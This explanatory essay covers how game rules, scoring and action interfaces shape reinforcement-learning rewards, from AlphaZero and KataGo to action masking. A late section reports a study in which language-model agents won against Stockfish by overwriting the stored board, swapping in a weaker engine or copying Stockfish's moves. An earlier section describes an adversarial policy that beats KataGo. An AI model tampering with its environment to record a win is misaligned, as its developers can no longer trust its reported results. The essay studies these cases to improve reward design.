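The code also has to implement the rules the designer intends. Eric Jang reports in *AutoGo*, the public code for a Go program built in 2026, that the best model so far "plays OK" but doesn't properly understand which groups of stones are alive. Jang attributes this to training with the Tromp-Taylor rules, a short rule set for Go that lets a computer score any final board without judgement. A simulator can implement those rules exactly, and a model trained on it can still play in ways that look like mistakes to people who score their games differently.

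### How AlphaZero used the rules, and what the games cost

AlphaZero chooses its moves by *tree search*, which simulates possible moves and replies. According to Silver and colleagues, the search needs the rules to work out the position after a sequence of moves, to detect that a game is over, and to score any line of play that reaches the end of the game. The same rules score the finished training games.

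The rules also determine which moves the network can choose. AlphaZero describes a chess move by the square a piece leaves and one of 73 ways to leave it, which gives 64 × 73 = 4,672 possibilities. Most are illegal in any one position, so the program sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the rest so that they add to 1.

The search has to take a position that may never occur in the actual game, try a move, and then go back and try another, so a program that can only play one game from beginning to end is not enough. *Multiplayer AlphaZero* (Petosa and Balch, 2019) calls this requirement "full access to a simulator of the environment". AlphaZero ran 800 of these simulations before every move in training.

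The simulator also has to be fast, because the learner needs millions of games. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in 9 hours, or about 1,360 a second. Two people playing hour-long games day and night would need about 5,000 years to play that many. In Go, AlphaZero played 21 million games in 34 hours, or about 170 a second.

Silver and colleagues used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Each first-generation TPU finished a chess game roughly every 3.7 seconds and a Go game roughly every 29 seconds. These figures come from the first published version of the work. Petosa and Balch, citing a later version, report that the Go training took 13 days.

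Applying the rules accounts for very little of this computation. At 800 simulated lines per move, a 300-move Go game takes 240,000 lines, most of which end with the neural network evaluating a new position. At 170 games a second, that would be about 41 million lines a second.

Koyamada, Okano and colleagues (2023), in *Pgx*, measured how fast the rules can run on their own. Pgx is a set of more than 20 game simulators, including chess, shogi and Go, written to run on the same chips as the neural network. It advances a thousand or more games together, one move at a time, without passing boards between the main processor and the accelerator. On one A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), even the slowest game ran at about 100,000 moves a second. On eight A100s, the simulators ran 7.4 times faster on average. In the four games that Koyamada and colleagues compared directly, Pgx was 10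 to 100 times faster than the existing Python libraries.

At 100,000 moves a second, Pgx on a single chip would finish about 330 games a second if each game lasted 300 moves, roughly twice AlphaZero's rate in Go on 5,000 older chips. The comparison is unfair to AlphaZero because the Pgx test chose its moves at random, which took almost no time. But it shows that simulating the rules is now a small part of the computation, and that most of the rest goes into choosing moves.

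That cost has fallen too. In 2019 Petosa and Balch estimated that repeating AlphaZero's Go training on their desktop machine would take years, and they studied three-player tic-tac-toe instead. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode of May 2026, Jang said that KataGo, an open-source Go program, cut the computing needed for a very strong player by a factor of 40 in 2020. Jang, who had worked on robots at Google and 1X, was rebuilding AlphaGo with AI coding tools. He said that work that had taken DeepMind a team of researchers and millions of dollars could now be done for "a few thousand dollars of rented compute". Since his own best model only "plays OK", that is probably the price of a serious attempt rather than of a program that matches DeepMind's.

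Jang also advises checking that the rules are correct, and that simulated games run reasonably quickly, before adding any search. A bug in the rules is much harder to recognise once a learner has adapted to it.

### What MuZero could do without

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, doesn't use the rules in its search. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced them with a neural network in three parts. The first turns the recent boards into a set of numbers, the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any reward. The third takes a hidden state and predicts which moves are promising and who will win. The hidden state doesn't have to describe the board, as long as these predictions are accurate. In training, Schrittwieser and colleagues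 checked the predictions against what happened over the next five moves.

MuZero's learned model replaced all three of AlphaZero's uses of the rules. The network predicts the effect of each move instead of computing it from the rules. The search has a list of legal moves only for the current position, but the network soon learns to give very low probability to moves that never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of the game, where the network has learned to keep predicting the same result.

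Schrittwieser and colleagues increased the learned model's chess input from 8 past boards to 100 so that it could predict draws correctly. A hundred half-moves is fifty moves by each player, the limit under the no-progress rule.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and did slightly better in Go. In Go, its search also performed as well as a search that used the true rules when both had 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. MuZero set new records in Atari video games, but searching beyond about 100 simulations per move brought no further gain, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate than in Go.

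A correct chess program ran every chess game MuZero trained on. It listed the legal moves in the current position, carried out the chosen move, and returned −1, 0 or +1 at the end. The network was learning to predict those results, so it could not supply them itself. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that MuZero played these board games "without any knowledge of the game rules", but that is true only of its lookahead.

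Suppose the network wrongly predicts that stalemate wins. The search then steers towards stalemate, the real game ends with a reward of 0, and training lowers the prediction. If the network's predictions were also used to score the games, every stalemate would score +1 and training would reinforce the mistake. An approximate model may therefore be good enough for looking ahead, as long as an exact program corrects it with real results.

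### Simulators of the physical world

Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped that learned models would help in areas with no perfect simulator, such as robotics and industrial control. A simulator of a robot arm has to approximate friction, bending parts, noisy cameras and motor delays. Smaller time steps usually make it more accurate but slower, whereas a chess simulator can be both exact and fast. Engineers also have no equivalent of perft, because nobody has a table of exact answers for how a real gripper will slip. They can check the simulator only against the measurements they have taken.

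A policy that works in simulation may work less well on the real machine. Engineers call this the simulation-to-reality gap, and its size can vary greatly between policies. Suppose a simulator gives a robot's fingers slightly too much grip. A fast grasp succeeds 98 per cent of the time in simulation but only 60 per cent on the real robot, while a slow grasp drops from 92 per cent to 90.

An engineer who had tested only the slow grasp would measure a gap of 2 percentage points between the simulated and real success rates, and might reasonably trust the simulator. Training in that simulator would then select the fast grasp, whose gap is 38 points. By the test of Skalse and colleagues, the two success rates are a hackable pair, even though the reward in both cases is whether the robot picked up the object.

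A common remedy is to vary the physics at random between episodes. If half the episodes used the real friction and half the exaggerated friction, the fast grasp would average 79 per cent and the slow grasp 91, so training would now favour the slow grasp. This works only if the range of conditions includes something close to reality, and the engineer has to guess that range in advance.

Training on the real robot avoids the gap but gives up the speed. Jang, who has worked on both, describes a Go system as many orders of magnitude faster than a robotics one. A robot that made one attempt a minute would take nearly 23 hours to get through as many episodes as AlphaZero completed in one second of chess training. Planning with a learned model still requires experience. Schrittwieser and colleagues designed a version of MuZero to use less data, and even that version needed 200 million frames of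 each Atari game, or about 39 days of continuous play.

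## Scoring a finished game so that every ending has one value

In the five-line training program, `over` detects that a game has ended and `result` turns the final state into a numerical reward. Both functions are easy to write for tic-tac-toe. But a game of Go ends when both players think there is nothing left worth playing, and people then settle the score partly by agreement. Somebody has to replace that agreement with a calculation before a program can learn Go from results.

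### Dead stones in Go

Go players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, each trying to control more of it than the other. A connected group of stones comes off the board when enemy stones fill every empty point next to it. Often both players can see that a group is doomed, so neither spends moves on capturing it. They call such a group dead and remove it at the end. Jang explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people do this by each declaring the game finished, going through which stones belong to whom, and playing on if they disagree.

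If a program that plays itself used its own network to judge which stones are dead, any mistake the network made about a group would enter the reward. Tromp and Taylor, in *The game of Go*, avoid this judgement by counting every stone left on the board. The game ends after two passes in a row. Each player then scores one point for every stone of their colour and one for every empty point that *reaches* only their colour. An empty point reaches a colour if a path of neighbouring empty points leads from it to a stone of that colour.

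Here is a finished game on a 5×5 board, with B for Black, W for White and a dot for an empty point:

```
W . B W .
. . B W .
. . B W .
. . B W .
. . B W .
```

Any Go player would call the white stone in the corner dead. White usually gets extra points, called *komi*, because Black moves first, but this example leaves them out.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Tromp-Taylor count | 5 stones = 5 | 6 stones + 5 empty points = 11 |
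| Count with the dead stone removed | 5 stones + 10 empty points = 15 | 5 stones + 5 empty points = 10 |

The nine empty points on the left reach both the black column and the white corner stone, so under Tromp-Taylor they count for neither player and White wins by 6. If the players remove the corner stone as dead before counting, Black wins by 5.

Black can fix this by capturing the stone before passing. That takes two moves, one on each empty point next to the corner. If White passes in the meantime, Black ends up with 7 stones and 8 empty points, which again makes 15 points. The capture doesn't lower Black's score because each new stone stands on a point that Black would have scored anyway.

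Japanese-style scoring counts surrounded empty points and captured stones, but not stones on the board. If the players agree that the corner stone is dead, Black scores 11, from 10 empty points and 1 prisoner. If Black has to play the capture out while White passes, Black fills two of those points and the score drops to 9. A programmer therefore can't have both sides keep playing until it's clear which stones are dead, because the extra moves can change the score.

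David Wu, who created KataGo, wrote a version of the Japanese rules that programs can use without a referee. KataGo's published rules add two clean-up phases after the ordinary game. In the later phase, players get a point of compensation for each move, so they can capture dead stones without losing points. The earlier phase changes only the rules on recapturing, because making both changes at once could cause an unnatural fight over the timing of passes.

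Wu had to correct even this careful version of the rules around the start of 2021, because it scored one kind of position differently from the Japanese rules. Networks trained under the old version may still evaluate such positions incorrectly when they run with the new code. Every ending has one value, but in a few rare positions that value still differs from the one a Japanese referee would give.

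The Tromp-Taylor rules also guarantee that every game ends. No move may recreate an earlier arrangement of the whole board, and two passes in a row end the game. A 5×5 board has $3^{25}$ arrangements, about 847 billion, so the players must eventually run out of new ones.

Playing until the count is right can take a long time. Jang says that strong players may stop as many as 100 moves before the board is full. A program could save those moves by resigning, but then the result would depend on an estimate of who is winning. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how KataGo trains without resigning. Once the losing side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5 per cent for five turns, the program plays on to the end but searches less before each move.

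KataGo has one way to end a game early without guessing the result. A group is *pass-alive* if the opponent could not capture it even if its owner passed for the rest of the game. Once every point on the board belongs to a pass-alive group or its territory, further play can't change the score, so the program can end the game.

### The pass attack on KataGo

A difference like the one between the two counts on the 5×5 board can make a strong program lose. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to beat one fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent learned to secure a corner of the board and leave stones scattered in the area that KataGo surrounded. A person would call those stones dead. KataGo passed, the opponent passed too, and KataGo lost because the scattered stones kept that area from counting as its territory.

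The attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played moves straight from its network, without search. Even at that setting, KataGo was about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the attacker took 20.4 days on one V100, a data-centre GPU, and used 0.13 per cent of the computing that went into KataGo. The attacker was otherwise a poor Go player that human amateurs could beat.

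Searching just eight positions per move did not reliably protect KataGo from the attack. An attacker that simulated this search won 88 per cent of games, while one that modelled KataGo as playing without search won only 15 per cent.

This may look like a technicality to a Go player, because in a club game the players would remove the scattered stones and KataGo would win easily. Some people suggested that KataGo passed because it had learned, or been set up, to play as humans do.

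Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use. Those were Tromp-Taylor rules, modified to remove enemy stones from areas enclosed by pass-alive groups. The experimenters had turned off KataGo's optional settings for passing more like a person. KataGo had trained under many rule sets, with the current one as an input to the network. No other set was more common than the modified Tromp-Taylor rules, but Wu put their share of the training data at only a few per cent, growing to perhaps 10 or 20.

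The rule change doesn't help on the 5×5 board. If Black kept passing, White could fill the two left-hand columns and capture the black column, so Black is not pass-alive and the corner stone stays on the board.

The reply is convincing for this experiment. The scoring program worked correctly, and KataGo chose the wrong move. This was not reward hacking, since the attacker won in the way its designers had asked for. But the Tromp-Taylor count is the wrong reward for a program meant to win under a Go club's rules.

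Wang and colleagues also tried a simple defence, prohibiting KataGo from passing unless all its remaining legal moves lay inside its own pass-alive territory. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games. In ordinary play without search, the defended KataGo won 456 of 1,000 games against the undefended one, so it was nearly as strong.

The defence created a new weakness in positions called *seki*, where opposing groups share their last empty points and whoever plays there first loses stones. The right move is often to pass. In one example, KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the defended version had to play into the seki and lost by 25.5. A later attacker beat both versions without relying on passing, by getting KataGo to build a circular group and then capturing it.

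### When a chess or shogi game has to stop

Checkmate and stalemate are exact, but many chess positions allow the players to shuffle pieces for ever. Besides threefold repetition, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side with no capture or pawn move. If nobody claims, the game becomes a draw automatically at the fifth appearance of a position or after 75 such moves. Silver and colleagues left out the claims:

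| What has happened | FIDE laws | AlphaZero's training |
|---|---|---|
| Third appearance of a position | Draw if claimed | Draw |
| Fifth appearance | Draw | Cannot arise |
| 50 moves each without progress | Draw if claimed | Draw |
| 75 moves each without progress | Draw | Cannot arise |
| Game reaches a preset maximum length | Play continues | Draw |

A simulator that followed the FIDE laws exactly would need an extra action for claiming a draw. Leaving out that action matters mainly against an opponent who forgets to claim. If the opponent forgets after 50 moves without progress, the stronger side has up to 25 more moves to win, and AlphaZero could not learn to use them in training.

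The order of the checks matters too. A checkmate on the 75th move meets the conditions for both a win and a draw, and the FIDE laws count it as a win. If the simulator checked the move counter first, it would score that win as a draw. In the preface to its laws, FIDE (2022) says they "cannot cover all possible situations" and advises reasoning from similar cases. People can leave some conflicts between rules to an arbiter, but a reward function has to return a number in every case.

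One ending, the *dead* position, is difficult to recognise. A position is dead if no series of legal moves could lead to checkmate by either player, as when only the two kings remain. The game is drawn at that moment. A training program that misses this wastes time playing on but still computes the right reward, because checkmate is impossible and the game will eventually be drawn under another rule.

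A chess player who runs out of time loses, unless the opponent could not have checkmated by any series of legal moves, in which case the game is a draw. According to *A Practical Algorithm for Chess Unwinnability* (Ambrona, 2022), the chess community thought this exception was too hard to compute, and servers didn't apply the rule rigorously.

Ambrona wrote a program that either finds a series of moves ending in checkmate or proves that there is none. *D3-Chess* reports the results of running it on the online server Lichess's records of more than 7.3 billion rated games, as of November 2025. The program found 184,936 games, or about one in 40,000, that the server had scored as losses on time when they should have been draws.

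The current version of CHA-Solver, *chasolver 3.0.0*, includes one of these games as an example. Each player had a king, a bishop and five pawns, and the pawns were locked together in a wall. White ran out of time and the server recorded a loss, even though Black had no possible checkmate. White could still have checkmated Black if Black had cooperated.

The software's fast check handles more than 700,000 positions a second, so a server can easily run it. The 2022 paper described the algorithm as complete, meaning that it always reaches an answer. But according to the current documentation, nobody has proved this, although the full search resolves every known legal position.

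The error is rare in games between people, but could become much more common if a program trained on the server's results. Training would favor steering towards locked positions whenever the opponent was short of time, since the server would reward the program for a win that the rules don't allow. AlphaZero avoided this issue in training because its players had a fixed amount of search per move and no clock.

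For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues stopped chess and shogi games that exceeded a maximum length, based on typical games, and scored them as draws. With a limit of 400 moves, for example, a player who could force checkmate on move 410 would get 0 where the rules of chess give +1, and the losing side would have a reason to stall. The network could at least learn to allow for this, because its input included the number of moves played.

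Overlong Go games were stopped and scored with the Tromp-Taylor count, which gives every stopped game a winner, but possibly the wrong one. If a game stopped just before Black captured the corner stone on the 5×5 board, White would get the win. A length limit is safest when hardly any games reach it, so a designer should record how many do.

Shogi, or Japanese chess, has another awkward ending. Many of its pieces attack mainly forwards, so a king that has crossed into the enemy camp is hard to checkmate, and tournament rules can settle such games by counting pieces. In AlphaZero's match against Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, Silver and colleagues set Elmo's option for this rule to "NoEnteringKing", so the match left out a way of winning that exists in tournament shogi. AlphaZero won 90 games, lost 8 and drew 2, and the setting probably can't account for such a wide margin.

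### What a draw is worth

Once the program can recognise every ending, somebody has to choose the numbers. With +1, 0 and −1, a certain draw is worth exactly as much as an even chance of winning or losing, because

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0.$$

Football leagues give 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. On that scale the gamble averages 1.5 points, so a player who wants points should turn down the draw. In general, if a win is worth $W$, a draw $D$ and a loss $L$, a draw is as good as winning with probability

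$$p = \frac{D-L}{W-L}$$

and otherwise losing.

| Win, draw, loss | Even gamble | Certain draw | Winning chance that equals a draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 3, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 33% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |

The exact values given to a win, a draw and a loss matter because a learner can only estimate how a game will end. When it compares a probable draw with a risky attack, those values determine which it prefers. A player who could see to the end of a game without dice would know which moves win, draw or lose, and would make the same choices under any values that rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss.

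The 3-1-0 scale also complicates self-play, because the players' combined score is 3 points for a decisive game but only 2 for a draw. Two players who each won one of two games would get 3 points apiece, while two draws would give them 2 apiece, so both would gain by taking turns to lose. With +1, 0 and −1, one player's gain is always the other's loss. A tree search relies on this to calculate the opponent's value from the player's own.

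In Go, a fractional komi, such as 7.5 extra points for White, prevents tied scores. With only two possible results, any reward that is higher for a win than for a loss favours play that maximises the chance of winning. AlphaGo Zero therefore estimated the probability of winning. Chess and shogi games can be drawn, so AlphaZero had to estimate the expected result instead.

### Slack moves and rewards for margin

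A reward for winning is the same whether a program wins by half a point or by 50, and whether it checkmates in 3 moves or in 30. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020) note in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* that programs trained this way often make moves that look plainly bad to people once victory seems assured. They call these slack moves.

If the program is right that it will win anyway, slack moves don't matter to a designer who cares only about winning. But its estimate may be slightly wrong, and Schmidt and colleagues say that slack moves occasionally erode an advantage until the result changes. A game lost this way is still scored as a loss, so the reward matches the goal, though it gives the learner little help in telling a comfortable win from a fragile one.

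The obvious remedy is to pay more for bigger wins. KataGo does this in its search, using a utility for each possible final margin $x$:

$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right).$$

Here $b$ is the width of the board, $x_0$ is the margin the network predicted at the start of the search, and $c$ sets how much the margin matters. Wu used $c = 0.5$ for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 after that.

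The arctangent flattens out, which discourages the program from chasing huge but unlikely gains. On a 19×19 board with $c = 0.4$, finishing 5 points above the prediction adds 0.066, and finishing 100 points above it adds only 0.352. The extra term stays between −0.4 and +0.4, so any win is worth more than any loss.

Even so, the program can choose a riskier move. In a position where KataGo predicts that it will win by 10 points, a move that makes that margin certain has a utility of 1. Another move usually wins by 15, for 1.066, but sometimes loses by half a point, for −1.129. The search will choose the second move as long as its chance of losing is below about 3 per cent, even though that move is worse if the designer wanted only to win.

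Wu also added the term because the margin matters when people use KataGo to analyse their games and when it plays handicap games. The network's prediction of who will win is still trained only on wins and losses.

Making the bonus smaller reduces the risk without removing it. If a win pays at least 1 and at most $1+\varepsilon$, and a loss pays −1, a learner may exchange a certain win for one with a chance of losing of up to

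$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2+\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is half a per cent. A designer can also decide first how many wins the extra margin is worth, then use the formula to set the bonus. Schmidt and colleagues mention another approach, used in the Go program SAI, which gives the losing side artificial points so that the winner has to build a larger lead.

Schmidt and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing a number for each outcome, so in their method the designer only ranks them, for example with fast wins above slow wins, then draws, and quick losses at the bottom. After each game, the program compares the outcome with those of recent training games. If it is better than a fraction $f$ of them, the reward is $2f - 1$. An outcome better than 80 per cent of recent ones earns 0.6, and the same win may earn less as the program improves.

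Because the reward for each outcome keeps changing, the network predicts the outcome rather than the reward. It might give a 60 per cent chance of a win in 11 moves, 35 per cent of a loss in 14 and 5 per cent of a draw. The program then looks up the current reward for each outcome and averages them, weighted by probability.

The test used a simple game with two chess kings on a board 3 squares wide and 9 long. A player wins by capturing the other king or reaching the far side, and a game that takes too long is a draw. Programs trained only on rewards of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss took a long time to unlearn moves that kept a winning position but delayed the win, and against a perfect opponent they sometimes ran out of moves. They never learned to hold out as long as possible in lost positions. Adding a hand-written reward for speed worked quickly. Programs trained with the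 ranking method started slowly, because at first there were no earlier games to compare with, but they then learned to play well without a hand-written scale.

The test favoured the hand-written reward because it scored every program with that reward's formula. It therefore marked the win-only programs on speed, which their own reward did not measure. The draws are stronger evidence against rewarding only the result, because the win-only programs drew positions they could have won.

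Ranking outcomes has a risk that is easy to miss. Imagine that the last 100 games contain 50 wins and 50 losses, all of different lengths. The slowest win beats 50 outcomes and earns 0. The slowest loss beats 49 and earns −0.02, while the fastest win beats 99 and earns 0.98. A program would then give up a certain slow win for a 60 per cent chance of the fastest win, even if it suffered the slowest loss the rest of the time:

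$$0.6 \times 0.98 + 0.4 \times (-0.02) = 0.58.$$

The ranking puts every win above every loss, but the worst win earns barely more reward than the best loss. Schmidt and colleagues offer an optional bonus for winning that widens this gap. In one test, the bonus sped up early learning, but the program then got stuck for a while making winning moves that delayed the end of the game. They acknowledge that the bonus adds another number to choose, which the method was meant to avoid.

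### Gammons and match scores in backgammon

In some games, the rules make a bigger win worth more. A backgammon player who removes all their pieces before the opponent has removed any wins a *gammon*, which counts double, so Tesauro's TD-Gammon predicted ordinary wins and gammons separately.

Two styles of play show why this matters. A cautious player wins 60 per cent of games and loses 40, with no gammons. An attacking player wins 30 per cent by the ordinary amount and 25 per cent by a gammon, and loses the remaining 45 by the ordinary amount. The cautious style wins more often, but the attacking style earns more points per game:

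$$0.60 - 0.40 = 0.20 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.30 + 2 \times 0.25 - 0.45 = 0.35.$$

If the players are adding up points, the right reward is +2 for winning a gammon and −2 for losing one. But backgammon players often compete in matches, where the first to reach a set total wins. As an example, take a match to 5 points in which each player has an even chance of winning at 4–4.

| Score before this game | Chance of winning the match, cautious | Chance of winning the match, attacking |
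|---|---|---|
| Ahead 4–3 | 80% | 77.5% |
| Behind 3–4 | 30% | 40% |

A player ahead 4–3 needs only one point, so the second point from a gammon is worthless and the cautious style is better. A player behind 3–4 wins the match with a gammon but only levels the score with an ordinary win, so attacking is better. A reward of +1 for each game won would undervalue the gammon for the trailing player, and a reward in points would overvalue it for the leader.

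It is simpler to treat the whole match as one episode than to work out a different reward for every match score. The score then becomes part of the state, and the program gets +1 for winning the match and −1 for losing it. The program then has to learn how much a gammon is worth at each score.

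## Closing off wins that the rules do not allow

The rules of chess don't allow a rook to move diagonally, but a player can still pick one up and move it that way. In a tournament, the opponent or an arbiter has to notice. Whether a learning program can break the rules depends on the *interface*, which is the set of outputs the learner can produce and what the surrounding code does with each one. The interface is closed if the learner can affect the game and its result only by making legal moves. A programmer can implement the rules of chess perfectly and still leave the interface open.

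### How AlphaZero's interface closed the game

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero 4,672 possible outputs for chess. Each is a move from a particular square, either a queen-style move (eight directions, up to seven squares), a knight jump or a pawn's promotion to something other than a queen. None of the outputs adds a piece to the board or reports a win. AlphaZero also sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero, which programmers call *action masking*.

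The encoding and the mask guard against different mistakes. A bug in the mask might have let AlphaZero learn to win by jumping its rooks over pawns, which is illegal in chess. AlphaZero still could not have changed the score directly, because no output in the encoding refers to the score.

A network usually gives each move a raw score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

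The program masks a move by replacing its score with a large negative number. Suppose three moves have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give them probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If the first move is illegal, masking it raises the other two to 73 and 27 per cent.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) proves that masking is compatible with policy-gradient learning, which adjusts a policy's probabilities directly according to the reward. It also shows that training does not change the raw score of a masked move, so the learner isn't taught that illegal moves are bad. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that training therefore punishes a legal action that turns out badly more than it punishes an illegal one.

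If a designer instead subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each illegal move, and the simulator carried out those moves, a win with one illegal move would still give the learner a reward of 0.9. The penalty would also add a second term to a reward that was correct without it.

A chess program can work out its mask from the game state it already holds, but masking outside games can require further information. In job-shop scheduling, which assigns work to the machines in a factory, the program has to detect that a machine has broken down before it can rule that machine out.

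The mask has to apply wherever a move can affect a real result, but it need not apply inside the learner's own lookahead, and MuZero doesn't use one there. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) decoded the positions in MuZero's lookahead during games of Gomoku (five in a row). Some had a stone placed on an occupied point, and others continued after the game was over. Positions past the end became more common as the game neared its finish and as the search grew larger. MuZero still played at a superhuman level, and its value estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end. The illegal moves in the lookahead could not win a game because they were never played in the real one.

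### When the interface is wider than the game

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes a five-in-a-row tournament that students in a graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin held in 1997 on an infinitely large board. Most entries searched ahead in the usual way. One was a neural network produced by simulated evolution, which repeatedly keeps the more successful networks and varies them. It gave the coordinates of its next move on an exponential scale, which let it name a very wide range of squares.

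The evolved network won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the game. On an exponential scale, raising a signal from 2 to 14 moves a coordinate from about 7 to about 1.2 million. A square grid with sides that long needs more than a terabyte at one byte per square, far more memory than a student's computer had in 1997.

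Lehman and colleagues call these moves "non-existent", though on an infinite board it is hard to say which rule of the game they broke. The wins came from the tournament's rule about crashes, which has nothing to do with getting five in a row. Changing the score for a crash would not have solved the problem. If a crash had counted as a draw, for example, any losing program would still have had a reason to crash its opponent. A finite board would have removed the opportunity.

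An unlimited playing area also caused trouble in a simulated game of hide-and-seek that Baker and colleagues published in 2020. According to *AI Finds A Way*, the hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall and run backwards behind it for ever. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. The hiders then learned to push ramps out through the new walls, where the seekers couldn't use them, and the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes to reach the hiders' shelter. They could ride the boxes because the action the designers had provided for moving around let agents apply a force to their own bodies even when they were off the ground.

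In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in StarCraft II, agents earned rewards while the game's built-in AI fought for them. Jakob Foerster recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that rewards were rising in the first experiments without reward shaping, so the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. The researchers then looked at the behaviour and saw that the agents had run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over the units and fought well. The researchers changed the boundary so that it could no longer do so.

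Running across the map is legal in StarCraft, and the resulting wins were real, but the designers wanted the agents to do the fighting. An equivalent in chess would be a move that made a grandmaster play the rest of the game for the program. The researchers could also have penalised agents for leaving the area, but that would have complicated a reward that already identified the winner correctly.

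### Language models told to beat Stockfish

A language model that works as an agent often has a much wider interface than a game-playing program. It may have a *shell*, where it types commands to run programs and read or change files. Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, tested what several models would do with a shell when the task was to win at chess. They released the study, *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, in 2025 and revised it for a 2026 workshop.

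Each model played Black against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human. The prompt told the model to win against "a powerful chess engine", to submit its moves by running a script, and to "take a look around" before starting. The script and the stored position were in the model's working folder. Everything ran inside a container, which separates a program from the rest of the computer. Software around the model led it through a loop of recording its observations, updating its plan, choosing a subgoal and running commands.

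The researchers counted attempts to win by means other than the model's own play, including failed attempts. They checked every run from the *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they act. For the other models, they used a language model as judge, and they report that their judges disagreed on up to 25 per cent of runs.

| Model | Attempts with the original prompt |
|---|---|
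| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 36% of 123 runs |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 88% of runs |
| DeepSeek R1 | Often |
| o1 and o3-mini (OpenAI) | None |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | None |

For o1-preview, 36 per cent is about 44 runs. o3 won no games by normal play. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently made attempts once the researchers told them that normal chess could not beat the engine.

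The zero for o3-mini is weak evidence of restraint because it couldn't use the game environment effectively. o1 also had an elevated rate of such failures, although the researchers suggest that OpenAI may have added effective guardrails. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control*, a fundraising post from December 2025, attributes the original result to "OpenAI's o1 model", but the paper reports that result for o1-preview and found no attempts by o1.

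The percentages describe one task and a handful of models that are now old, and they may not hold for o1-preview at other times. Bondarenko and colleagues saw it interfere with the game consistently in dozens of runs before 23 December 2024, but kept no full records of them. Its behaviour was more varied in the recorded runs, which took place after 30 December. The researchers note that companies sometimes update a model without announcing it.

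Some models overwrote the stored position with one in which Black was winning, so that Stockfish resigned. Some replaced Stockfish with an engine that was easier to beat, and some ran another copy of Stockfish and played the moves it chose. o1-preview won only by changing the board, while o3 also won by replacing the engine.

Overwriting the board lets a player win from a position that no legal sequence of moves led to. The other two methods don't break the rules of chess. A win over a weaker engine can end in a real checkmate, but the opponent is the wrong one. Copying Stockfish's moves resembles what happened in StarCraft, where the moves were legal but the learner wasn't choosing them.

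### Was it a game of chess?

Critics of the study object that changing a game file is not cheating in itself. A programmer might do it to check that Stockfish resigns when it should, and a chess player might do it to practise winning positions. The same change would be cheating in a tournament, or while a friend was out of the room. In Searle's terms, what an action counts as depends on the context, and the prompt gave very little, with no mention of a tournament, a measurement of chess ability or any rule about files. The model had a shell, an invitation to look around, and a task it had almost no chance of completing by playing well. It could reasonably take that for a lateral-thinking puzzle.

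The critics compare the model to someone locked in a room that opens only when a powerful chess engine loses. If the prisoner edits the game file and leaves, it would be unfair to announce that the prisoner cheats at chess. They also imagine a homeowner who waves at some scattered branches and tells the landscapers to clear up the mess. The landscapers also remove an unlabeled sculpture made of branches that stood next to the mess. We learn from this that the homeowner gives bad instructions, but we learn little about the landscapers.

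Defenders reply that people who ask for a win at chess nearly always mean a win by the rules, and that the models know those rules. They add that several models given the same prompt did not tamper with the game. The critics could answer that those models may have understood the situation less well.

Changing the prompt answered part of the objection. When Bondarenko and colleagues removed the invitation to look around, o3 paid less attention to the scoring script but used its own copy of the engine twice as often. When they stopped calling the engine "powerful", o3 made fewer attempts but did not stop. In one published run, a model acknowledged that editing the files might seem unconventional but added that "there are no explicit restrictions against modifying files". Both sides can cite this run, because the model knew the edit was unusual but had also considered whether the task ruled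 it out.

None of the prompts told the models to win only by legal play, so the study can't distinguish a model that misunderstood the task from one that understood it and ignored what the experimenters wanted. The critics are right that the percentages don't measure a tendency to cheat. An experiment that explicitly banned illegal play would come closer to measuring it.

A developer setting a reward doesn't have to settle that argument. Bondarenko and colleagues tested finished models, so the wins didn't reinforce any behavior. But if a developer trained a model in the same set-up, with +1 for each recorded win, it would earn as much for rewriting the board as for checkmate. Training would make rewriting the board more common, whatever the model took the task to be.

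### A closure audit

A designer can check an interface before training begins:

1. List every action the learner can take. Include resigning, running out of time, doing nothing and sending output that the program can't interpret.
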